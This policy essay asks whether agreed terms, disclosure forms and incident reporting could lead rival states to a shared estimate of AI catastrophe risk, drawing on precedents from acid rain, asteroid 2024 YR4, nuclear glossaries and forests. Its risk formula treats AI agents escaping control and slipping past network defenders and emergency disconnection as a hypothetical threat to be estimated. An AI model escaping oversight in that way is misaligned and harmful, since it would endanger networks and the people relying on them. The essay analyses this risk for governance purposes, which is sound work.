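State A: λ = 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001, so P is about 0.1 percent

State B: λ = 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1, so P is about 9.5 percent

If the states published only these results, each might conclude that the other was reckless or hysterical. The forms show that they agree on exposure but differ by a factor of 5 on the event rate and 20 on the barriers. Together, these account for the whole hundredfold difference between the resulting rates. Swapping one state's inputs for the other's, one at a time, shows how much each input changes the result.

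| Yearly probability of catastrophe | State A's b (0.01) | State B's b (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A's r (0.01) | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State B's r (0.05) | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can be used to calculate each input's share of the disagreement. The base-10 logarithms of 5 and 20 are 0.70 and 1.30, which add up to 2, the logarithm of 100. The fivefold difference in the event rate therefore accounts for 35 percent of the gap, and the twentyfold difference in the barriers accounts for 65 percent.

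Incident data can narrow the 35 percent of the disagreement that comes from r. State A expects one escape every ten years and State B expects one every two. Five years without an escape would have a 61 percent chance under State A's estimate but only 8 percent under State B's, so State B should lower its r. Three or more escapes in that time would have only about a 1 in 70 chance under State A's estimate, so State A should raise its r. If both eventually settled on an r of 0.02, the annual probability of catastrophe would be 0.2 percent for State A and 3.9 percent for State B. Their rates of catastrophe would still differ by a factor of 20.

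Data on the barriers would take much longer to collect. Even State B expects them to hold in four escapes out of five, so the states would learn little from one harmless escape. The barriers would have to hold 14 times in a row before State B's figure looked implausible by the usual 5 percent standard. At the agreed rate of one escape every five years, that would take 70 years. If State B were right, a catastrophe would probably happen before then.

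The states could make faster progress by listing the barriers separately. Suppose State A thinks that the defenders of outside networks miss an escaped agent 1 time in 10, and that an emergency disconnection then fails 1 time in 10. State B's figures are 4 in 10 and 5 in 10. The states could release 30 harmless test agents into networks whose owners had agreed to it. State A would expect the defenders to miss 3 of them and State B would expect 12, so one exercise could largely settle the point. If State A proved right about the defenders, State B's b would fall to 0.05 and its yearly probability to 1 percent, against State A's 0.2 percent. They would still have to argue about the emergency disconnection, because no government will cut off a large part of the internet as a test.

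### Will states write boilerplate?

A government could comply with all this by writing "low, based on expert judgement" in every field. AI companies' reporting suggests this is a serious danger. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so they counted 23. At least one report fully met 8 of these, another 8 were partly met at best, and no report met the other 7 even partly. For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

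None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. All three came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. But they had also chosen some of the most detailed reports of the time.

The missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. It had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

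*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found worse reporting. It covered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, on many subjects besides safety. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders provided 16.6 percent of these details and the developers none. A state reporting on its own AI industry would be in much the same position as the developers.

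More specific questions would help. McCaslin and colleagues asked, for example, what experience the question-writers had, rather than asking vaguely how developers had built a test. A form for states could similarly require the number of escapes used to estimate r, with a date for each, and a numerical range for b. An official could still enter a range as wide as 0.0001 to 1, but everyone would see that the state had declined to answer.

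Other states could also score the forms. STREAM gives 1 point for each criterion that a report satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. These points measure only the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard even if its risk assessment is badly flawed. State A could get full marks even if its b were wrong by a factor of 20. A long form can also go unused. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation which people have to fill in by hand has rarely been widely adopted.

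### Will disclosure expose secrets?

The details that would best support a value for b would also help attackers, and companies have trade secrets to protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a similar problem for international scientific reports on AI, which miss the latest proprietary information if they rely on peer-reviewed research.

States could solve part of this problem by publishing ranges instead of exact values. State A could say only that its b is between 0.001 and 0.1, and State B that its b is above 0.1. State A's yearly probability of catastrophe would then be between 0.01 and 1 percent, and State B's would be at least 4.9 percent. An attacker would learn almost nothing about any particular safeguard, but the two governments could still tell that they disagreed and that the barriers were the main reason.

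States should also use the last field to declare what they leave out. State A wouldn't have to publish the records of its exercises, but it would have to say that they exist, that they affect b, and whether b would be higher or lower without them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that one developer say more about its criteria for redacting information and set them in advance, so that it has less discretion later. States could agree beforehand on a short list of acceptable reasons for withholding information, such as protecting intelligence sources or the details of a working attack.

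Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for omitting sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party and that party confirms this in the report. In related work, the independent evaluator SecureBio has assessed several unreleased models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and published some of its findings separately from the developers. But neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept the word of the other country's institutes about that country's safeguards. They could use specialists from a third country if they could agree on one and were willing to show the specialists their records. Sometimes the existence of an exercise is itself secret, so a state can't even declare the omission.

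### Will a listed assumption gain authority?

Once State A has entered 0.01 for b, a minister may tell parliament that the safeguards are 99 percent reliable. Costanza and colleagues observe that the people who produce a number usually know how rough it is, but that others assume it is good. Kovacic notes that researchers in science and technology studies have long argued that numbers don't simply describe the world and are as much a part of policymaking as values are. Next year's officials may also start from 0.01 because it is already on the form. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can stay closer to earlier values than the evidence justifies.

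The form could require a sensitivity test, in which a state recalculates the result with each input at both ends of its range. Suppose State A's range for r is 0.005 to 0.02, and its range for b is again 0.001 to 0.1.

| Input that varies | Lowest yearly probability | Highest yearly probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event rate (r) | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Barriers (b) | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Anyone quoting State A's 0.1 percent could then see on the same page that b alone might make it ten times higher or lower. The NUSAP grade printed next to the 0.01 would make it look much less like a measurement. Journalists and ministers could still ignore the range and the grade, but a rival government's analysts probably wouldn't.

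Sensitivity tests work much less well for assumptions that aren't numbers. van der Sluijs and colleagues couldn't fully test theirs, because changing an assumption often means building a new model, so they asked experts to estimate the effects instead. State A has assessed no pathway except escaped agents, and varying r and b can't show how much that omission matters. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works. State B has already filled in a separate form for biological weapons. State A could be required to put a number on that pathway too, either by adopting State B's figure or by explaining why its own is lower.

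## Earlier cases in which states agreed on methods before numbers

The partial steps on AI are too new to show whether they lead to a shared probability. States have taken similar steps on other subjects, in some cases decades ago, including air pollution in Europe, asteroid impacts, nuclear terminology and the world's forests. For each of these four, we can ask what states agreed on first, whether a shared number followed, how long it took and what caused it. Only the asteroid case produced a probability, so "number" here means any figure that several states accept as a basis for decisions.

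### Sulphur across borders

In 1968, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that rain over Scandinavia was becoming more acidic and harming fish, and that much of the sulphur responsible came from British and Central European industry. In November 1979, 32 countries and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Wettestad (1996), in *Acid Lessons?*, traces its origin partly to the Cold War, since governments in East and West were looking for a subject they could cooperate on. The signatories promised to "endeavor to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". They set no emission figures and mentioned sulphur dioxide only as the pollutant to start with.

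The countries also had a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, which grew out of an earlier OECD project. EMEP collects national emission figures, measures pollution in air and rain at a network of stations, and uses weather models to calculate where the pollution goes. By the mid-1990s it had about 100 stations in 33 countries, with two coordinating centres in Oslo and one in Moscow. Both sides of a divided continent relied on it. A 1984 protocol divided the cost among the members, and the budget for 1995 was only about $1.9 million.

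The first shared number came in 1985, when 21 countries agreed in Helsinki to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The target was a round figure and the same for every country, although a tonne of sulphur does far more damage in some places than in others. Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23 percent of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980, refused to sign.

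The second number took until June 1994 and was based on much more science. Researchers had worked out *critical loads*, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term. These loads depend on local conditions such as the soil. Negotiators of the new protocol, signed in Oslo, also had RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. According to IIASA, they used it in "optimization" mode to find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a given environmental target.

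The calculation starts from the sulphur that lands in a region j:

D_j = Σ a_ij × E_i + B_j

E_i is country i's emissions, a_ij is the share of them that lands in region j, and B_j is the amount that arrives from elsewhere. EMEP's models supplied the shares. The computer searches for the emissions that keep D_j at or below the target in every region at the lowest total cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two countries pollute a lake district. Country U emits 1,000 kilotonnes of sulphur a year, and 2 percent of it lands in the district. Country V emits 400 kilotonnes, and 10 percent lands there. The district therefore receives 20 + 40 = 60 kilotonnes a year. Its critical load is 20, and the governments want to close half of the 40-kilotonne gap, so they need to reduce the sulphur landing there by 20 kilotonnes a year. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs $500 in Country U and $1,000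 in Country V.

| | Cut in U | Cut in V | Removed from the lakes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent for both | 300 kilotonnes | 120 kilotonnes | 18 kilotonnes | $270 million |
| Cheapest solution | None | 200 kilotonnes | 20 kilotonnes | $200 million |

The equal cut costs more and misses the target. But under the cheapest solution Country V pays for everything, and it would probably object. In the real calculation, Country U would also have had to cut because its pollution reached other regions, and costs would have risen as the cuts got deeper.

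Twenty-six parties signed the 1994 protocol, this time including Britain and Poland. They aimed to close at least half the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads, with a different target for each country. Britain's was a cut of 80 percent from its 1980 level by 2010. The protocol entered into force on 5 August 1998 (Sands and Galizzi 2012, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*). The 1979 convention had contained no figures. States agreed on a crude number six years later and a calculated one after almost 15 years, and the calculated one became binding after nearly 19.

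### Did measurement or interests change?

The science may explain part of this, but countries' interests also changed. West Germany opposed strict limits until 1982, when it reversed its position after reports that air pollution was killing its own forests. Britain exported much of its sulphur to its neighbours and gained little from cutting it. By 1994 it had privatised its electricity industry, and the new companies were replacing coal with gas, which contains hardly any sulphur, so Britain could promise an 80 percent cut at a much lower cost.

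The emission figures also support this explanation. The 21 parties to the 1985 protocol cut their emissions by about 48 percent overall, and Wettestad reports that all of them reached the target. But Britain cut its emissions by 37 percent without having signed, and Russia cut its emissions by about 50 percent while its economy was collapsing. Wettestad points out that a country can comply with an agreement without making any effort, for example because of a recession or a change of fuel. Still, he found midway through the period that the signatories were, on average, doing markedly better than the others.

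Interests alone don't explain the form of the 1994 agreement. If governments had only become more willing to cut, they could have replaced 30 percent for everyone with 50 percent for everyone. Instead they accepted targets that varied with where each country's sulphur landed, which they could have calculated only with something like EMEP and RAINS. Measurements also affected governments' interests. The German government changed its mind because of what people had observed in German forests, even though the worst predictions for those forests didn't come true. Interests probably decided whether a government would sign, and the model probably had a large influence on the terms.

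The shared number didn't require perfect reporting either. The convention's small secretariat didn't try to fill gaps in national reports or correct misleading ones, because it didn't want to embarrass governments. Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and the European Community hadn't even reported their base-year emissions of nitrogen oxides, which a 1988 protocol covers. Sulphur was easier, because anyone who knows how much coal a country burns and how much sulphur the coal contains can estimate the emissions independently.

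### An asteroid in early 2025

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that would come very close to Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 100 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. Within weeks, separate groups in the United States and Europe were publishing the probability that it would hit.

They could do this because astronomers had agreed long before on how to record their observations. Observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts in a standard format, which includes the time, the object's position in the sky and a code for the observatory. Anyone can download the data. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa, each calculate the object's possible orbits from the data. The probability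 of an impact is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each one fits the observations.

On 29 January 2025, ESA (2025) put the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.2 percent, consistent with independent estimates from NASA and NEODyS. BBC Sky at Night Magazine (2025) lists most of NASA's later figures, and ESA's highest estimate is in its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

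| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact | Published by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January | 1.2% | ESA |
| 7 February | 2.3% | NASA |
| 17 February | 2.6% | NASA |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA |
| 18 February | 2.8% | ESA |
| 19 February | 1.5% | NASA |
| 20 February | 0.28% | NASA |
| 23 February | 0.005% | NASA |
| 25 February | 0.001% | ESA |

At the peak, NASA's figure was only about 11 percent higher than ESA's. By comparison, the figures from the two invented states that filled in the disclosure form differed by a factor of 100, and those from the American nuclear regulator and the industry it regulates differed by a factor of about six for the same plants.

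Astronomers expected this rise and sudden fall. Suppose observations show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, that every point on the line is equally likely, and that Earth is on it. Earth is about 12,756 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 percent. Better observations then shorten the line to 450,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 2.8 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Usually the line eventually becomes short enough to exclude Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero. A journalist who saw only the first two figures might reasonably but wrongly expect the third to be higher.

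The *Torino scale* turns such figures into a rating from 0 to 10 for the public, much as the International Nuclear Event Scale does for nuclear accidents. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was rated 3, the second-highest rating ever, according to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*. Only the asteroid Apophis was rated higher, at 4 in 2004. The rating for 2024 YR4 stayed at 3 while the probability of impact rose from 1.2 to 3.1 percent, and the rating fell to 0 by 25 February. Astronomers calculate a Torino rating from the probability of impact and the energy the impact would release, whereas the AI capability scales try to do without a probability.

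The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was shared in nearly every sense. It concerned a defined event on a stated date, and governments had agreed through the United Nations on a network, the International Asteroid Warning Network, to act on it. The network issues a formal notice if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, and it did so for 2024 YR4. The first estimate above 1 percent came 33 days after the asteroid was discovered, and the danger was practically gone 27 days later.

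The preparation took much longer. In March 1998, the head of the Minor Planet Center announced that another asteroid, 1997 XF11, would pass extremely close to Earth in 2028 and might hit it. Other astronomers found photographs of it from 1990 and ruled out a collision within about a day. The embarrassment led specialists to agree to check one another's results before announcing an alarming one. Between 1999 and 2002, the groups in Pisa and at NASA then started automatic systems for calculating impact risks.

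The groups agreed mainly because they all used the same observations and the same law of gravity. It also helped that nobody had much to gain from a wrong answer. That could have changed if the probability of impact had kept rising. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through Africa to South Asia. A deflection mission that pushed the asteroid only part of the way could have moved the point of impact from one country to another, and those countries would have cared a great deal about whose estimate the mission's planners used.

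### 227 nuclear terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. These states, often called the P5, are supposed to negotiate towards disarmament. At a meeting in London in 2009 they considered sharing definitions of nuclear terms, according to joint statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They also reported on their nuclear doctrines and capabilities, which were a more sensitive subject than definitions. BASIC (2015), a British think tank, describes an uncomfortable meeting at which some states were much more open than others.

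Before the governments produced their glossary, a committee of American and Chinese scientists had compiled one of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The US National Academies credit it with leading to the governments' version. This is encouraging for the unofficial American and Chinese glossary of AI terms, whose participants can't commit their governments either.

The P5 set up a working group in 2011, led by China. Experts met in Beijing each September from 2012 to 2014 and worked by consensus. The resulting glossary (P5, 2015) defines 227 terms in six chapters, on subjects that include arms control, nuclear testing, the production of nuclear material, and safety and security. The P5 also explain that the definitions don't alter the meaning of any term in an agreement or a national law, and don't commit any country to a position in future talks.

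The glossary's defenders made fairly modest claims for it. In a joint statement published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the five wrote that the work was increasing mutual understanding and would make later discussions easier. Critics compared the glossary with what the treaty asks for. While the glossary was still in preparation, Acheson (2013) cited it in *NWS labelled "persistent underachievers" in the NPT yearbook* as an example of "extremely underwhelming" activities. Pugwash (2015), a scientists' disarmament organisation, called it "a crumb from their table".

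The five submitted the glossary in May 2015 to a conference that reviews the treaty every five years. The conference failed to reach consensus a few weeks later because of a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* (2015) suggests that differences over disarmament might have prevented consensus anyway, because many states without nuclear weapons objected to the lack of new commitments and deadlines. The P5 later stopped meeting for two years. When they resumed, they included a second phase of the glossary in a five-point work plan, which Hoell (2019) describes.

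The second edition, which the P5 (2022) submitted on 31 December 2021, added 60 terms and a chapter on verification, monitoring and inspection. Three days later, the leaders of the same five states declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and its president put Russian nuclear forces on heightened alert. The 2022 review conference also failed, as did the one in May 2026, the third in a row to fail (Inter Press Service, 2026).

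The five states have never published a joint estimate of the probability of nuclear war, and the glossary was never meant to produce one. They did keep talking, as the glossary's defenders had predicted. In December 2024 their experts discussed nuclear doctrines in Dubai, and under British chairmanship in 2025 they exchanged views on strategic risk. The brief public statements about these talks don't show whether the glossary improved them, and the countries obviously had other reasons to talk. The glossary also shows how long it can take to agree on terms when five governments must consent to every word. At the same pace, a glossary of AI agents started in 2026 would be ready around 2030 but would describe the agents that existed when work on it began.

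### The forum on forests

Governments tried to agree on a forest convention before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia and other countries with large tropical forests refused because they saw it as an attack on their right to use their own land. Officials continued the talks in two successive UN panels, and after five years they had a long list of proposals for better forest management but no treaty. In 2000, governments created the UN Forum on Forests, which all UN members can join.

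In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls the forum "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". He asks why governments that couldn't agree on a policy didn't just stop the talks. Part of his answer is a global norm that governments should deal with environmental problems together. A government can satisfy this norm by attending a powerless forum while giving up almost nothing, whereas walking away would make it look irresponsible.

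In an interview with Andrée and Katz-Rosene (2021) for *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, he went further and argued that states use such institutions as an excuse for doing nothing else. His earlier claim was about why governments create empty institutions, while this one is about their effects. It would worry supporters of partial steps more, and it is harder to prove.

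The forum's early record supports the first claim. Its secretariat found that by 2004 most countries hadn't decided whether to carry out the earlier panels' proposals, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. The European Union had predicted that the 2005 session would be a turning point. Delegates provisionally agreed on four goals, such as "reversing the loss of forest cover", without setting amounts or deadlines. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 May 2022* (2022) reports that they left even the mandate for a voluntary text to later negotiations.

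One reply from the forum's defenders is that it eventually produced a number. In 2017, the UN adopted a strategic plan negotiated through the forum, with a target of increasing the world's forest area by 3 percent by 2030. The forum took about 16 years to reach this target, which is voluntary. Forest area has continued to shrink, so the target has had little visible effect, but a completely empty institution would not have produced one.

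Another reply is that the forum can't have caused a deadlock that predated it. Governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992 and again later in the 1990s, and they might well have failed without the forum. The forum also didn't stop them from acting elsewhere. They negotiated payments for protecting forests under the climate convention, and in 2021 more than 140 countries promised in Glasgow to end forest loss by 2030. Dimitrov could answer that these measures are also mostly voluntary. To show that the forum did harm, he would need evidence that a government was ready to accept a binding limit and dropped the idea because the forum existed. Such evidence would be hard to find, because officials rarely record that they joined a forum as an excuse for avoiding binding limits.

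Better terms and data don't always lead to commitments. States agreed on how to measure forests, for example, but not to limit their loss. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has surveyed the world's forests since the 1940s. It defines a forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over 5 metres tall that cover more than 10 percent of the ground. Environmental groups complain that this includes timber plantations, but governments report on the same basis, and much of what they report can be checked by satellite.

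### Comparing the cases

| Case | Agreed first | Shared number | Time taken | Likely main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air pollution | General duty to reduce; joint monitoring | Yes, national emission cuts | 6 years for a round figure, 15 for calculated ones | Changed interests, with a model to divide the cuts |
| Asteroids | Format for observations | Yes, a probability | Decades of preparation, then 33 days | Shared data and known physics |
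| Nuclear glossary | 227 definitions | No | None 11 years after publication | No state sought one; high stakes |
| Forests | Forum without powers; broad goals | Only a voluntary target | About 16 years | Producers' opposition |

Governments can bargain over an emission cut because it is a promise. If one side wants 70 percent and the other 90, they can settle on 80. They can't sensibly settle the chance of an asteroid impact this way, because it is an estimate. A shared probability of AI catastrophe would also be an estimate, but governments would be under pressure to bargain over it, because accepting a high figure could oblige them to restrict their own companies.

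Some of the earlier cases rested on settled physics. Sulphur is conserved between a chimney and a lake, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit years ahead. Critical loads were less certain, since they depend on how soils and fish respond, but chemists could test them in the field. No comparable law predicts when an AI agent will try to escape or whether a defender will notice. In the formula λ = E × r × b, researchers can count exposure (E) and measure something like r in repeated tests, but they can't derive b, the probability that all the barriers fail, from physics. The states that agreed on a nuclear glossary faced a similar problem, because scientists understand nuclear weapons extremely well but still can't calculate how likely a government is to use one.

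Astronomers and EMEP's stations could observe the same things repeatedly. By 18 February 2025, astronomers had made 370 observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 over 55 days, and EMEP's stations measured the same kinds of pollutants year after year. AI incidents, however, come from systems that developers keep replacing, so a new observation may be of little use for assessing the next model.

Another difference is that asteroid 2024 YR4 was already going to hit or miss, and astronomers only had to find out which. Richard Binzel, who invented the Torino scale, said of it that "Nature already has settled the question" (quoted in Felton, 2025, *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*). Whether there will be an AI catastrophe is not yet settled. If governments published a probability of 5 percent and developers responded with better safeguards, the probability would fall,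 and nobody could tell afterwards whether the 5 percent had been right. Anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore have to specify what they assume about future safeguards, which astronomers can mostly ignore.

The modelling was done by a neutral body, IIASA, which scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War had founded in 1972, with American and Soviet participation. This made it easier for governments to accept a calculation under which some of them would pay more than others. Wettestad also points to a working group between the scientists and the politicians, where officials could discuss the findings without having to decide on them at once. He thinks this may have protected the science from political conflict, but admits this is mostly speculation.

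The closest equivalent for AI is the International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Its job is to summarise existing research, so it would need a new mandate and specialist staff to run a model like RAINS. A model of barriers would also need detailed data on safeguards, which AI developers are reluctant to share, whereas governments had little reason to hide how much coal they burned.

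Asteroid monitoring offers an alternative to a single modelling body. Several centres separately calculate the probability of an impact from the same public data, and people trust the result largely because the answers match. The United States and China might find this easier than accepting a common institution, since each could keep its own modellers and exchange only the inputs. But AI risk has no settled physics to calculate from, so their answers probably wouldn't match, at least at first. The exercise would then be useful mainly for finding out why they differed.

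Norway and Sweden wanted cuts in the sulphur they received from other countries, but Britain, which sent its sulphur abroad, resisted. The United States and China are in Britain's position on AI, since they have most of the leading developers and would bear most of the cost of any limits, while a catastrophe could hurt everyone. Countries without large AI companies are more like Norway and could press for a common estimate of the risk. But an estimate that only they accepted would change little, just as the 1985 protocol couldn't directly cut sulphur from the three large emitters outside it.

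Stakes can change, as they did for West Germany when its own trees seemed to be dying. Governments might take a common estimate more seriously after an AI system had done major damage at home. AI is a more favourable case than sulphur in one respect, because the countries that build the systems wouldn't be safe from them. A British power station did most of its damage far from British voters, whereas an escaped AI agent could attack American hospitals as easily as foreign ones. The forest case is less encouraging, because countries that cut down forests also suffer from soil erosion and floods, but they still judged that the timber and farmland were worth more.

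### What four cases can't settle

These cases illustrate particular outcomes and are not a random sample. The air pollution convention is famous because it worked. Many other joint monitoring schemes and lists of terms have probably been forgotten, so well-known cases are likely to make partial steps look more successful than they are. On the other hand, critics cite the forum on forests because it is an unusually clear failure.

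Four cases can cover at most four of the 16 possible combinations of four factors that are each either present or absent. In the asteroid case, all the conditions were good except that there was no single modelling body, so it can't show which condition mattered most. The forests case suggests that good measurement isn't enough when the stakes are against an agreement, but it doesn't show that a change in the stakes would have been enough without the measurements.

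In a fifth case, governments signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985 to protect the ozone layer, again without any required cuts. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed that by the end of the century they would halve their use of the main chemicals that damage it. Scientists hadn't yet established what was causing the hole over Antarctica, and forecasts of future ozone loss still varied widely. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. Someone who had studied ozone instead of sulphur would probably think that governments can agree on numbers quickly, even when the science is disputed, provided the largest producers can see a way to profit.

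## Whether partial steps lead to a common estimate, and in what order to take them

Agreements on terms, reports, scales and disclosures could move states towards a shared probability of AI catastrophe. They could also lead to *substitution*, in which a partial step reduces the pressure for a common estimate and states never agree on one. The history of air pollution gives some support to the first possibility and the forum on forests to the second, but neither case settles what will happen with AI.

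### Agreeing on what to do but not why

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two judges might both order a factory to stop polluting a river, one because she thinks fish matter in themselves and the other because he thinks the factory broke a contract. States make such agreements too. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

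Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when a shared practical problem is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. They were writing about two groups of researchers, one worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about more advanced future systems, but the same conditions apply to governments. A government that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and one that puts it at 1 in 10 may both want to be told within hours if an AI agent enters a power company's network. The first may want this only because it fears mistaking an accident for an attack.

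This explains how rivals can take a partial step, but not why they would go further. An incompletely theorized agreement works because the parties set aside their deeper disagreement. Stix and Maas call such an agreement a stopgap and warn that reaching one too early can cut short the conversation that might have changed people's minds. It can also be brittle. Suppose an agent escapes inside one country and never crosses a border. The government that fears catastrophe would expect a call, but the government that fears a misunderstanding would see no reason to make one.

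They worry most about agreements on vague principles, where the parties stop arguing about their differences but get no practical action in return. A promise of "joint guardrails" is much closer to such an agreement than a rule about who must telephone whom.

The best reply is that estimating can itself be the practice states agree on. Two governments could agree to fill in an assumption-disclosure template every January without agreeing on what the answers mean or what anyone should do about them. This would put their disagreement in writing, in a form that evidence could change.

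### Shared data and familiar colleagues

Sharing evidence often brings people's estimates closer together, but only if they interpret the evidence in the same way. Suppose two governments both think there is a 50 percent chance that current safeguards are adequate. Then they learn that a company caught an escaped agent after 20 hours. State A thinks this outcome is four times as likely if the safeguards are adequate as if they aren't, because the company did catch the agent. State B thinks it is only half as likely, because adequate safeguards would have caught it in minutes. By the rules of probability, State A should now be 80 percent confident in the safeguards and State B 33 percent, so the shared evidence has moved their estimates apart. They could have discovered earlier that they interpret such evidence differently if each had stated on its disclosure form what evidence would change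 its estimate.

Working relationships might also help. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with both American policymakers and Soviet scientists. This helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited both superpowers' defences. The scientists had to persuade people that each side would answer the other's missile shield by building more missiles, and they could do so without a shared probability of nuclear war. Similarly, AI specialists could perhaps agree on how an agent would get past a set of safeguards well before they agreed on how often it would succeed.

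But officials leave, and their successors may not be interested. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "a breaking of the seal" and that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. Very little followed for about a year and a half. Sullivan said the team didn't seem particularly interested until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. It is plausible that the scare led to talks so quickly because officials had already worked on the idea of an emergency channel, but that would be hard to show.

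### How a partial step could become a substitute

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work, which they called *decoupling*. A school may require certified teachers and a standard curriculum, although hardly anyone checks what happens in the classroom. Decoupling can last for decades because an inspection might embarrass everyone involved. In the same way, a government could open an AI incident office, adopt the OECD's form and publish an annual report that the officials who decide on model releases and chip exports never read.

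Agreements that have little effect at first can still matter later, though. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, largely to get its post-war borders accepted, and its leaders probably expected the human rights clauses to have little effect. The next year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to record violations, and Western governments raised its findings at later conferences. Researchers, journalists and opposition politicians could use an AI reporting duty in the same way, by asking why a known incident is missing from the record. This will work better in countries where they can ask publicly.

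In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most of their treaties because they mostly choose treaties that require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement matters little. They defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If every party promises to do what it was going to do anyway, compliance will be perfect and the depth will be zero. The United States and China already test each other's AI models, for example, so a promise to continue would be very shallow. A duty to hand over the records of every failed safeguard would be deep, and neither government has offered that.

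A shallow agreement does harm only if it displaces a deeper one. There was no deeper agreement to displace in May 2026, when Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. The danger comes later, if a serious incident makes people demand a real assessment of the risk and governments point to the channel they already have instead of carrying one out.

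A third way to end up with a substitute is to fix a format before anyone knows what the estimate will need. For decades, astronomers reported asteroid positions in an 80-column format, inherited from punched cards, that had no room for the uncertainty of each measurement. The International Astronomical Union approved a replacement with a field for it in 2015, but many observatories had software built around the old format and took years to switch. Astronomers still calculated impact probabilities by estimating typical errors for each observatory, so the old format made the work harder but didn't prevent it. An AI incident record that contains no information about exposure is harder to repair, because there is no typical number of system-years an analyst could use instead.

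Leaders can also claim success too early. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. A leader who can announce an agreement without defining its terms has little reason to spend political effort on defining them.

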